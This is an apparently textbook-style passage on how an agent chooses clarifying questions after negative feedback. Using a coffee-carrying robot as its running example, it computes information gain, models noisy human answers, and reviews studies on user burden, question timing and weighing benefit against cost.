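More data may not correct these errors, because people tend to find the same explanations plausible. If several people blame the laptop for frowns that had nothing to do with it, each answer shifts the same weight in the same direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in ratings used to train language models. Inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict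 on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

After an ambiguous frown, the robot can first ask whether anything was wrong, or combine that question with the reason question: "Was anything wrong with the way I went? If so, what?" Either approach makes it easy for the person to say that nothing was wrong.

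## How much each answer tells the agent

An agent can estimate what it would learn from a question before asking it. It lists what might be true, gives each possibility a probability, and works out how much each answer would change those probabilities. By this calculation, the coffee robot would learn slightly more by asking for the reason, if the person always answers accurately. This can change once the robot allows for mistaken answers, because some questions are much harder to answer than others.

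### Bits in a truthful answer

Entropy, the H in the earlier formula for information gain, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where each p is the probability of one possibility. H is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. A question's information gain is the expected drop in H.

Suppose the robot detects a frown after carrying the mug over the laptop, and the chance of a real error is 0.6, as in the earlier detector example. The robot considers five explanations.

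| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing was wrong | 0.4 |
| Too close to the laptop; go left | 0.2 |
| Too close to the laptop; go right | 0.1 |
| Too close to the person's arm; go left | 0.2 |
| The mug was tilted; level it | 0.1 |

The total uncertainty is 2.12 bits, slightly more than if there were four equally likely explanations. For now, we assume that the person answers every question truthfully and tells the robot if nothing was wrong.

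If the robot asks "Was that wrong?", a "no" leaves no uncertainty, while a "yes" leaves four explanations and 1.92 bits of uncertainty. Since the robot expects a "yes" 60% of the time, the expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.6 × 1.92, or 1.15 bits. The uncertainty before the answer was 2.12 bits, so the confirmation question yields 2.12 − 1.15 = 0.97 bits.

If the robot asks what it should have done, only the answer "go left" leaves any doubt about what the problem was. That answer has a probability of 0.4 and leaves one bit of uncertainty, because the problem is equally likely to have been the laptop or the person's arm. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.4 bits, and the correction question yields 1.72 bits.

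If the robot asks why the route was wrong, only the answer "the laptop" leaves doubt, because the robot still doesn't know which way to go around it. That answer has a probability of 0.3 and leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so on average 0.28 bits remain and the question yields 1.85 bits.

The agent learns more from the reason question only because of how this list pairs faults with remedies. It would learn more from a correction if there were five ways round the laptop, and more from a reason if "go left" could be the remedy for five different faults.

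If the robot asked for both the reason and the right action, the two answers together would identify the explanation. The second answer would add only 0.28 bits if the reason came first, or 0.4 bits if the right action came first. Asking the person to confirm the error after either answer would add nothing, because a truthful person would already have revealed whether anything was wrong.

If the person says "no, not like that" instead of frowning, the probability that nothing was wrong falls to 0.05. If the robot scales up the other four probabilities to match, the total uncertainty is almost the same, at 2.11 bits. But the confirmation question now yields only 0.29 bits, because the robot can already predict the answer. The correction question yields 1.48 bits and the reason question 1.67.

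### What the agent needs to know

The robot may not need to tell all five explanations apart. It only has to know what to do to deliver the next mug across the same table, so it can treat the two "go left" explanations as one. If it has to plan routes across other tables, it needs to know what was wrong. The gains below are in bits and use the original probabilities.

| Question | All five explanations | What to do next time | What was wrong |
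|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Correction | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Reason | 1.85 | 1.45 | 1.85 |

A correction is more useful than a reason if the robot will do this job only once more, but the reason is more useful if the robot will work in the house for years.

Some of what a person says may be irrelevant to later tasks. The method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) splits a chat user's feedback into separate points. A language model then classifies each point by whether it should change the chatbot's default behaviour, apply only under certain conditions, or have no effect on training. If the person tells the coffee robot, "That was right over my laptop, and I wanted sugar", the robot should use only the first half to learn about routes.

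### Treating answers as choices

To allow for mistakes, the robot needs a model of how people choose their answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to choose the option that scores best under their own reward function, but not always:

P(c) = e^(βR(c)) / (e^(βR(c₁)) + … + e^(βR(cₙ)))

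Here c₁ to cₙ are all the options, R(c) is the score of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Researchers call this the Boltzmann or noisy-rational model. The formulas in earlier sections for comparing paths and naming features have the same form.

Suppose a person values three routes at 2, 1 and 0 points. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, they choose the best route 67% of the time, the next best 24% and the worst 9%. If β is 3, they choose the best route 95% of the time.

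A reward function can score a route but not a word or a push, so the robot also needs a rule that links each option to a behaviour. Jeon and colleagues give such rules for many kinds of feedback, including kinds that closely match the three questions.

| Question | What the person chooses from | The behaviour a choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | "It was fine" or "It was wrong" | The robot's own route, or the route the person had expected |
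| Correction | Every push they could give the arm | The robot's route, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Reason | Every remark they could make | Any route consistent with the remark |

What the person could have said but didn't is part of the evidence. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stop. Similarly, the coffee robot should not respond to "not over my laptop" by keeping the mug.

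The agent also learns nothing from an answer about what all the options have in common. No matter how the person pushes the arm during a delivery, the bent route still ends at the same spot on the table, so the push can't show whether that was the right place for the mug, although a complete demonstration could.

### When some answers are wrong

For yes-or-no questions, the effect of mistakes has a simple formula. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use it in a version of the game Battleship in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about a board that only the other can see:

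IG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", ε is the probability that the person gives the wrong answer, and h is the entropy of a two-way outcome. For the mug, p is 0.6. If 10% of answers are wrong, the gain is 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits, compared with 0.97 for truthful answers. The gain falls by almost half because the robot can't tell which answers are wrong and has to doubt all of them.

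People make mistakes at about this rate, even on factual questions. In the games that Grand and colleagues recorded, 42 people answered 931 yes-or-no questions with 92.5% accuracy while looking at the board. At that accuracy, the mug question would give the agent 0.59 bits. People may be more accurate when the question is about their own opinion, or less accurate if they are being polite.

The person's mistakes also reduce the value of corrections and reasons. The table shows the information gain in bits if the person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other possible answers.

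| Share of answers that are wrong | Confirmation | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 1.72 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If all three kinds of answer are wrong equally often, the agent still learns more from asking for the right action or the reason than from asking whether it made an error. But it learns less from a reason that is wrong 20% of the time than from a truthful yes or no.

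Invented reasons similarly reduce what the robot learns. Suppose the person always names the true fault when there is one, but invents a fault half the time when nothing was wrong, in the same proportions as the real faults. The reason question then yields 1.20 bits instead of 1.85, even if the robot allows for this habit. If the person always invents a fault when nothing was wrong, the gain is 0.88 bits, and the robot would learn more from a truthful answer to "Was that wrong?" After the spoken complaint, when the chance that nothing was wrong is only 0.05, inventing a fault half the time lowers the gain only from 1.67 bits to 1.50.

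### Harder questions get noisier answers

A detailed answer can save an agent a lot of trial and error. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* shows that in some problems an agent can learn exponentially faster from feedback in words than from reward alone. Suppose a robot has ten settings with two options each, and the person likes only one of the 1,024 combinations. "That was wrong" rules out only one combination, but if the person names every wrong setting, the robot can fix them all at once.

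This works only if the person can give that answer accurately. Under the choice model, an open question gets a noisier answer when many options seem almost as good as the best one. If β is 1 and the best route scores one point more than the only alternative, the person picks the best route 73% of the time. With twenty such alternatives, they pick it 12% of the time. A long list is less of a problem when the best route stands out. If all twenty alternatives score five points less, the person still picks the best route 88% of the time.

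Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that information gain already takes this difficulty into account. They rewrite the formula as

IG = H(answer) − E[H(answer | ω)]

where ω is the person's true preference. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences they might have. A good question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the person can answer with confidence.

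In their example, a household robot needs to learn how fast to move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Both terms are close to one bit, so the gain is close to zero. The coffee robot would also learn almost nothing by asking whether it should pass 29 or 31 centimetres from the laptop.

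An earlier method, volume removal, chooses questions by how many candidate reward functions the answer is likely to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it can rate a choice between two identical movements as highly as any other question. They then compared it with information gain, using 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also saw the behaviour the robot had learned, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

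Those experiments used only choices between two movements. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explains that a demonstration usually provides more information, since such a choice provides at most one bit. But people find it hard to control a robot arm with many joints, and they may have habits they don't want the robot to copy. The paper cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, and more demonstrations wouldn't correct that kind of error.

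Which kind of feedback is most informative can depend on what the robot has already learned and how accurately the person can give each kind. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot learned most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later, when only details were left to settle. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that demonstrations are most informative when the person is reliable (high β) and comparisons when the person is unreliable (low β). An unreliable person who can demonstrate any path will often choose one that reveals little about their preferences. In a comparison, the robot can leave such paths out.

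The robot also needs a realistic estimate of β for each kind of feedback. Suppose 20% of the person's reasons are wrong, with the errors spread evenly as before, but the robot assumes that only 1% are. After hearing "the laptop", it will be 99% sure that the laptop was the problem, although the true probability is 84%. Ghosal and colleagues showed that overestimating a person's reliability can do serious harm and underestimating it does much less, so they advise erring on the low side.

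They also tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons in a simple navigation game. The game had slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from each person's other answers helped the robot learn from demonstrations, and helped especially when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

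The researchers needed to recognise people's mistakes to make these estimates, so they told people which goal to pursue. A household robot rarely knows a person's goal, so it would have to judge the person's reliability from their later reactions, as it does with stated reasons.

Neither paper tested reason questions, but some evidence suggests people find them hard to answer. In *Feedback by Design*, several participants struggled to explain what was wrong with a chatbot's answer. One said they sometimes knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it so that the model would understand. Explaining why a paragraph sounds wrong is much harder than saying "It was right over my laptop", so a writing assistant should expect more errors in the reasons it gets.

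### What agents have learned in practice

The number of bits in an answer sets an upper limit on what the agent can learn from it, but how much it does learn depends on its training method. Researchers at Meta found this when they collected several kinds of feedback on the same chatbots (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022, *Learning New Skills after Deployment*). They paid workers to chat with bots that could search the internet and to mark each reply as good or bad. If a reply was bad, the worker described the problem in their own words and chose its cause from a menu. Depending on the cause, the worker then wrote a better search query, selected the useful part of the search results, or wrote a better reply.

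The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. The table shows how many of their replies people then judged good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text description of the problem | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad, used to choose among draft replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad, used to guide each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
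| Corrected reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Faulty step identified and corrected | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Faulty step corrected, plus good or bad | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrected replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than verdicts did, but SeeKeR gained more from verdicts. In the first round of training data, however, the workers gave a verdict on all 38,523 replies and wrote only 6,601 corrections. Each correction may therefore have helped as much as several verdicts, even for SeeKeR.

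Free text, the closest match to a reason, helped less than expected from the calculation for the mug. The training method probably explains much of this. The researchers trained the chatbots to predict what the user would write, and this training did not require them to work out what a complaint implied for the next reply. Xu and colleagues did not rule out that better methods would get more from the same text.

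In the most useful single kind of feedback, the worker blamed the search query and wrote a better one. This gave the chatbot both a reason and a correction, which it could use to train the part that had failed. Workers picked the reason from a menu, which kept it simple. But they were paid to answer after every reply, and Xu and colleagues warn that asking for this much detail could drive ordinary users away.

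*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks, most of them about walking or driving. Descriptions of features generally produced the best behaviour, although demonstrations worked best on one swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions lost less accuracy than ratings and comparisons.

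The simulated descriptions were unusually precise, which weakens this apparent evidence for reason questions. A program grouped similar situations and gave each group its average true reward. This is like a person telling the robot exactly how many points it loses for every position near a laptop. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

They also found that a more accurate reward function did not reliably lead to better behaviour. On a task with a simulated humanoid, reward functions learned from demonstrations matched the true one poorly but still produced nearly expert movement. An agent that chooses questions only by how much they reveal about the reward function may therefore ask some questions about details that never affect its behaviour.

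Language models don't always make good use of an answer either. In the user study for *In-Place Feedback* (2025), people who commented on a model's text complained that it repeated mistakes they had corrected and undid changes they had accepted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when models revised an answer using feedback, a larger share of their changes were substantive rather than stylistic. But an automated judge preferred second drafts written without the feedback. A judge that scores general quality may not reward a change that matters mainly to one user.

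Errors in feedback can also build up when an agent keeps learning from its users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night on the day's attempts at online shopping tasks. A separate model used simulated users' reactions to judge which attempts had succeeded. One version mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. Across 97 two-week runs with various ways of judging success, runs tended to end with worse performance when more of the accepted attempts were actually failures (rank correlation −0.81).

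A more cautious version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined slowly because they had too few examples to learn from, even though few of the accepted attempts were failures. An agent that learns only from clear answers may therefore need to ask more questions.

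Asking more questions doesn't help if the person can't judge the result. Kongsilp also tested the models on customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's records. The model that read the reactions interpreted them correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A customer who believes a refund has gone through will say nothing was wrong whether or not it has, so the answer has an information gain of zero. Before asking, the agent should check the records itself and show the customer the result.

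## What each question costs the person who answers

Information gain does not measure the effort of answering. When the coffee robot asks what it should have done, the person has to stop typing, think of a better route, and perhaps stand up to move the arm. User burden has several parts, which researchers measure in different ways.

| Cost | With the coffee robot | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
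| Time | Listening to the question and answering it | Seconds |
| Mental effort | Working out what was wrong with the route | Ratings, or reaction time on a second task |
| Physical effort | Guiding the arm round the laptop | Ratings |
| Annoyance | Hearing the same question for the third time | Ratings, or the share of questions the person ignores |
| Interruption | Losing the thread of an email | Effects on the person's own task, or preferences about timing |

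Cakmak and Thomaz note that researchers most often measure time. Ratings usually come from standard questionnaires, such as the NASA Task Load Index, which includes a question about how irritated, stressed and discouraged a task made the person. To measure mental effort without relying on people's own judgment, researchers can give them a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. The more attention the main task takes, the later they press.

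### Seconds to ask and seconds to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz timed both the questions and the answers. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda. After seeing each skill demonstrated twice, Simon asked two scripted questions about it. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Type of question | Example | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
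|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.11 | 3.31 | 17.42 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.36 | 24.07 | 31.43 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.56 | 7.17 | 16.73 |

The label questions took longest to ask because Simon performed the whole motion first. A robot responding to a frown can skip that step, so its confirmation question takes the person little more time than hearing one sentence and giving a three-second answer.

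The average for feature questions includes several cases in which a non-native English speaker did not understand and the experimenter repeated the question. Without these cases, the average answer took 4.07 seconds, about as long as an answer to a label question. But Cakmak and Thomaz count the repetitions as part of the effort of answering, because the repetitions suggest that feature questions are harder to interpret. The 4.07-second average is a better guide for a robot whose questions the person already knows.

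Neither figure measures how long people take to answer "Why was that wrong?" Simon's feature questions needed only a yes or no, and putting an objection into words probably takes longer. The 24 seconds for a demonstration may be too high for many corrections, since people had to perform the whole skill. Pushing the arm away from the laptop or saying "go round the back" would usually be quicker.

### Which answers feel easy

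Before testing Simon, Cakmak and Thomaz studied the questions people ask when learning. They reasoned that people can easily answer the kinds of questions they ask. Twelve people watched videos of four simplified tasks, such as stacking coloured circles as a stand-in for making a sandwich, then asked questions and tried the tasks. They asked an average of 41 questions each in about 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% asked whether an action was correct and 4% asked for a demonstration.

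The learners had little reason to request demonstrations, because they could replay the videos at any time. Only 10% of their feature questions were open-ended, such as "How far do I lower it?" A robot that followed people's habits would therefore ask "Was I too close to the laptop?" more often than "Why was that wrong?" Learners also used an action or gesture with 59% of their feature questions. One held up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. A robot could similarly point at the laptop while asking about it.

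When Simon's 18 teachers ranked its questions, 13 chose feature questions as the smartest and 11 chose demonstration questions as the least smart, and these differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001). Ten found label questions easiest to answer, compared with five for feature questions and three for demonstration questions, but that pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The teachers also disagreed about which questions taught Simon the most (p = 0.94), partly because they had different ideas of what "informative" meant. Each type of question was always paired with the same skill, so some teachers may have been judging the soda or salt task itself rather than the type of question. One said the soda question "actually made me think", which may be why it seemed smart and was harder to answer.

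In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared the effort of different kinds of answers more directly, in a larger experiment with 144 people recruited online. Half taught a program to land a simulated spacecraft, and half taught one to caption images. Each person gave four kinds of answers.

| Type of answer | Spacecraft | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
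| Showing | Fly it with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give a flight a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Select the best part of a flight | Select the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

People answered five questions of each type. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, how confident people were in it, and how quickly they pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink. After each set of five, people rated their mental effort, their frustration, and how complex and how easy to use they found that way of answering.

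In both tasks, people found Evaluating the most demanding, frustrating and needlessly complex. They also took longest over it and ranked it last. Koppol and colleagues had expected people to struggle more as the number of possible answers grew. If a flight has ten moments, a person can give one of two verdicts on the whole flight, but could mark any of 55 continuous stretches as the best. To choose a stretch, the person also has to remember the flight well enough to compare its parts. In the caption task, a program had generated the captions, so some may have been wrong, and people may have been looking for evidence that wasn't there.

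Showing did not fit this expectation. People found it one of the easiest ways to answer, even though four controls and ten moments allow more than a million ways to fly the spacecraft. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts. A pilot steers towards the landing site without considering every possible flight, just as people caption a picture without going through every word they know.

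Showing is probably harder when it means moving a robot's arm. In the experiment with Simon, there was one valid way of pouring cereal that no teacher demonstrated. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute this to the difficulty of moving the arm's joints into the position it required. Physical effort can therefore affect what the robot learns as well as tire the person. If the far side of a table is hard to reach, people may lead the arm round the near side even if they prefer the far side. A confirmation question can reveal that preference, because the robot performs the movement and the person only has to approve it.

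The reaction times didn't match people's ratings. In the caption task, people reacted to the pink circle fastest during Evaluating, although they said it took the most effort. In the spacecraft task, the only significant difference was that they reacted more slowly during Showing than during Categorizing. Koppol and colleagues note that people spent longer on Evaluating, which may have given them more opportunities to respond to the circle. Flying the spacecraft also kept people's eyes and hands busy, which could slow their reactions even if the flying felt easy. A designer who measured only reaction times would have chosen Evaluating for the caption task, and users would have disliked it.

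Koppol and colleagues class corrections as a form of Evaluating but did not test them. People in the study only selected the best part of a flight or image, so the low ratings for that task don't show that people find it hard to say what an agent should have done. The results are more relevant to ARC, in which people mark the good and bad parts of a path. Marking a path may take more effort than demonstrating with a keyboard, though finding where a delivery went wrong could be easier than finding the best part of a flight that crashed.

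People's preferences also depended on the task. For the spacecraft, they liked Showing best, then Sorting, then Categorizing. For captions, the order was reversed. The easiest question for one job may therefore not be the easiest for another.

### Doing part of the work for the person

People often repair misunderstandings in conversation, and they usually do so quickly. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) covers 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages. About once every 1.4 minutes, a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said so that the speaker could fix it.

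Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners in every language they studied used three main kinds of question when they had trouble understanding a remark. After "Huh?", the speaker has to work out the problem and usually repeat the whole remark. "Who?" asks for one missing piece. "She had a boy?" offers a guess, which the speaker can confirm with one word. The longer and more specific the question, the shorter the answer. Listeners tend to choose the most specific question they can, and use "Huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping speech or another activity has kept them from following. On average, the question and answer together are only about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

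An agent can reduce the person's work by asking a more specific question. "Why was that wrong?" leaves the person to do nearly all the work of identifying the problem, just as "Huh?" leaves a speaker to work out what the listener missed. "Which part of the route was wrong?" narrows the search, and "Was I too close to the laptop?" needs only a yes or no. But a speaker normally knows what they said, while someone who frowned at a robot may not know exactly why and may accept a wrong guess.

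Chatbot users also seem to prefer repairs that leave them less to do. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked 203 online workers to compare pairs of scripted conversations in which a chatbot misunderstood a request. In one script, a customer wants to add their daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot treats this as a request to add a new card. The chatbot could respond in eight ways. It could act on its best guess, ask the customer to try again, ask whether its guess was right, list several possible requests, transfer the customer to a human, or give one of three kinds of explanation of which words it had or hadn't understood.

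Across 1,624 comparisons, people preferred the list of options to each of the other seven responses. Clicking an option saved them from rephrasing and retyping the request, although some disliked the extra reading. They also valued "none of the above" as a way out. Their second choice was for the chatbot to point out the words it hadn't understood, which showed them what to rephrase. People described the confirmation question as polite, but some disliked reading and answering an extra message. The confirmation question did not rank significantly below acting on the best guess, asking the customer to try again, or transferring them to a human.

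People's preferences changed when the customer's second attempt also failed. Transferring the customer to a human ranked last in scripts where the repair worked, but second in scripts where it didn't. After two failures, the coffee robot might also do better to set the mug down within reach than to ask a third question.

These preferences came from people reading scripted conversations, not from customers trying to get something done. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable chatbot might offer the wrong options and make the user start again several times. The scripted chatbot also detected its own confusion, whereas an agent that was confident about its action until the person frowned may have no good options to list.

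### How often to ask

Even a question that takes three seconds to answer can become a nuisance if the agent keeps asking it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use paper shapes to teach a robot named Simon simple concepts, such as that a "house" is a pink triangle above a square. Each person taught four concepts, one per session. Simon asked no questions in the first session. The other three sessions came in varying order. In one, Simon asked a question after every example; in another, only when the person's examples were no longer teaching it much; and in another, only when the person invited questions.

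Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Simon learned significantly better with questions, but how often it asked made no significant difference. Constant questioning left people feeling less in control than the two approaches with fewer questions. Some felt bombarded, although one person found it easy because they "didn't have to think". When the researchers asked people to choose between the other two approaches, two thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The other third preferred to let Simon decide, which they found less effort and more balanced.

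People were free to ignore Simon's questions. They answered a larger share when the questions were constant, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more. One likely reason is that a smaller share of the constant questions were useless. Simon could ask the person to change only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes requested an arrangement it already understood as a step towards a more useful one. These requests made up a larger share of its questions in the sessions where it asked less often, and people often declined them. Some declined after testing Simon and finding that it already knew the answer. People did decline more of the useful questions under constant questioning.

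A second possible reason, according to the researchers, is that people who had led the lesson from the start were reluctant to hand over control later. They recommend that robots avoid questions that teach them nothing, and that they establish early who will lead and then stick to it. People in this experiment had come to teach, but someone trying to finish an email while a robot brings them coffee would probably tolerate fewer questions.

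Recent work on language-model agents also distinguishes useful questions from useless ones. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, calculate the cost to the user's attention by adding up, for every question in a session,

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both scores. A question gets a lower v if the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. If the coding assistant asks, "May I add a new library?" and the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, it costs 1.2 units. A rambling question about which database the project uses, which the assistant could find in the files, might score 12 and 1, for a cost of 2.3 units.

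The researchers tested this measure by showing people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When people expected one conversation to take more effort than the other, that conversation scored higher on the measure 75% of the time. The measure therefore captures some differences in effort that a count of questions misses.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per session. A limit of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of their task score. When agents checked each planned question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand fell by a further 13%, with little effect on the score.

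Models that asked more questions did not necessarily gain more from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 improved their scores more than twice as much per unit of cost as any of the other models. But another language model played the users in these sessions, and a simulated user doesn't get tired or leave, so the results don't show how many questions a real customer would tolerate. They do show how many questions an agent can omit without doing much worse.

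### When to ask

A useful question can come at a bad time, especially if the person is busy. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this with 71 people who rated a robot partner by pressing keys while playing *Space Invaders*. In two of the six games, the robot reminded them to give feedback, either just before its spaceship first crossed to their side of the screen to help or just after it had returned.

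In the ten seconds after an early reminder, people gave feedback at 22.03 key presses per minute, compared with 11.99 after a late one. They also responded sooner, in 3.24 seconds on average instead of 6.35. The researchers had expected faster responses to the late reminder, because by then people had already seen the new behaviour. They suspect that the early reminder worked better because it drew attention to something that was about to happen. The effect was brief, with no significant difference over whole games. People also gave less feedback after the second reminder than after the first.

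In its reminder, the robot asked half of the people for feedback "so we are a better team" and the other half "so I am a better player". People who heard the team wording found the robot less annoying. They rated its annoyance 1.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the other group. They also felt that their feedback was more helpful, but they did not give more of it.

An agent can ask about a frown only after the action that caused it, but it can ask in advance for feedback on its next attempt. The coffee robot could say, "I'll take this one round the far side. Tell me if that's better." The person then knows what to watch for and can answer with one word. Candon and colleagues tested only key presses, but they suspect that timing and wording would matter even more for corrections, which take more attention to give.

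Programmers also seem to care about timing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in which a coding assistant that took the state of the work into account reached 90% preference, compared with 47% for a persistent version. It also cites a trial in which delaying code suggestions raised the share that programmers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. These were suggestions, but a question can break a programmer's concentration in the same way.

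Frequent interruptions can also make the agent's work worse. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that asked a client all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything beforehand, and 7 succeeded only when it could keep asking. With the other model, the numbers were 29 and 3. One possible explanation is that each new answer changed the agent's earlier decisions. The test measured the quality of the software, not the burden on the client, but a client who answers everything at once also has fewer interruptions. After a developer rejects its work, an assistant could likewise stop and ask everything it needs to know before starting again.

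Sometimes the user has already told the agent the right action. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked a coding agent to update a project's README file, which describes the project to newcomers. The agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. If the agent had then asked "What should I have done instead?", the user would have had to make the same request a third time.

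### Less checking afterwards

Answering questions may also make people less careful with what the agent produces next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one.

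People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied with it, but they spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who had not. They accepted 60% of all recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 46%. For faulty recommendations, the rates were 52% and 39%. People who had answered questions were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. If burden were measured only in seconds, the shorter reviews would look like a benefit.

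The assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations, whereas people who answered no questions got randomly chosen options. This second group may have rejected more recommendations partly because they liked them less. But this can't easily explain why people missed more faults in the parts they had been asked about, since everyone in that comparison had answered questions.

Zheng and colleagues studied questions asked before a first answer. Someone who has just caught an agent's mistake may stay more alert than someone questioned that early. But a developer who has explained that the project accepts no new libraries may check the next version mainly for new libraries and overlook a broken test. The agent can make this less likely by listing what else it changed and which of the developer's other requirements it hasn't yet tested.

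## Choosing which question to ask, or whether to ask

An agent should ask the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden on the person answering it, or ask nothing if no question's benefit exceeds its burden. The benefit is how much better the agent expects to act once it has the answer. The agent can compare benefit and burden only if it measures them in the same unit, such as seconds of the person's time.

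### Weighing benefit against cost

Suppose the coffee robot has detected a frown and considers the same five explanations as before. Given these explanations, the right action with the next mug could be to keep its route (probability 0.4), go left (0.4), go right (0.1) or hold the mug level (0.1). The robot's best guess therefore has a 40% chance of being right.

A truthful answer to the confirmation question raises that chance to 80%. The robot keeps its route if the person says "no, it was fine" and goes left if the person says "yes, it was wrong". Going left is then correct two times out of three. A reason raises the chance only to 90%, because the robot may still go round the laptop on the wrong side. A correction raises it to 100%.

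Now suppose the person would give up 20 seconds to get a delivery they like instead of one they dislike. From each question's benefit, the robot can subtract the average answer time in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, which was 3.3 seconds for confirmation, 24.1 for a demonstration and 7.2 for a question about a feature. If only one more delivery remains, the confirmation question has a benefit of 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds and takes 3.3 seconds to answer, so its net benefit is 4.7 seconds. With more deliveries the benefit grows, but the person still answers only once. The table shows the net benefit in seconds.

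| Question | 1 more delivery | 5 more deliveries | 10 more deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 4.7 | 36.7 | 76.7 |
| Correction | −12.1 | 35.9 | 95.9 |
| Reason | 2.8 | 42.8 | 92.8 |

The best question changes from confirming the error, to asking for the reason, to asking for the right action as the number of deliveries grows. If only one delivery remained and the person would give up 5 seconds to get it right, the figures for all three questions would be negative, so the robot should ask nothing.

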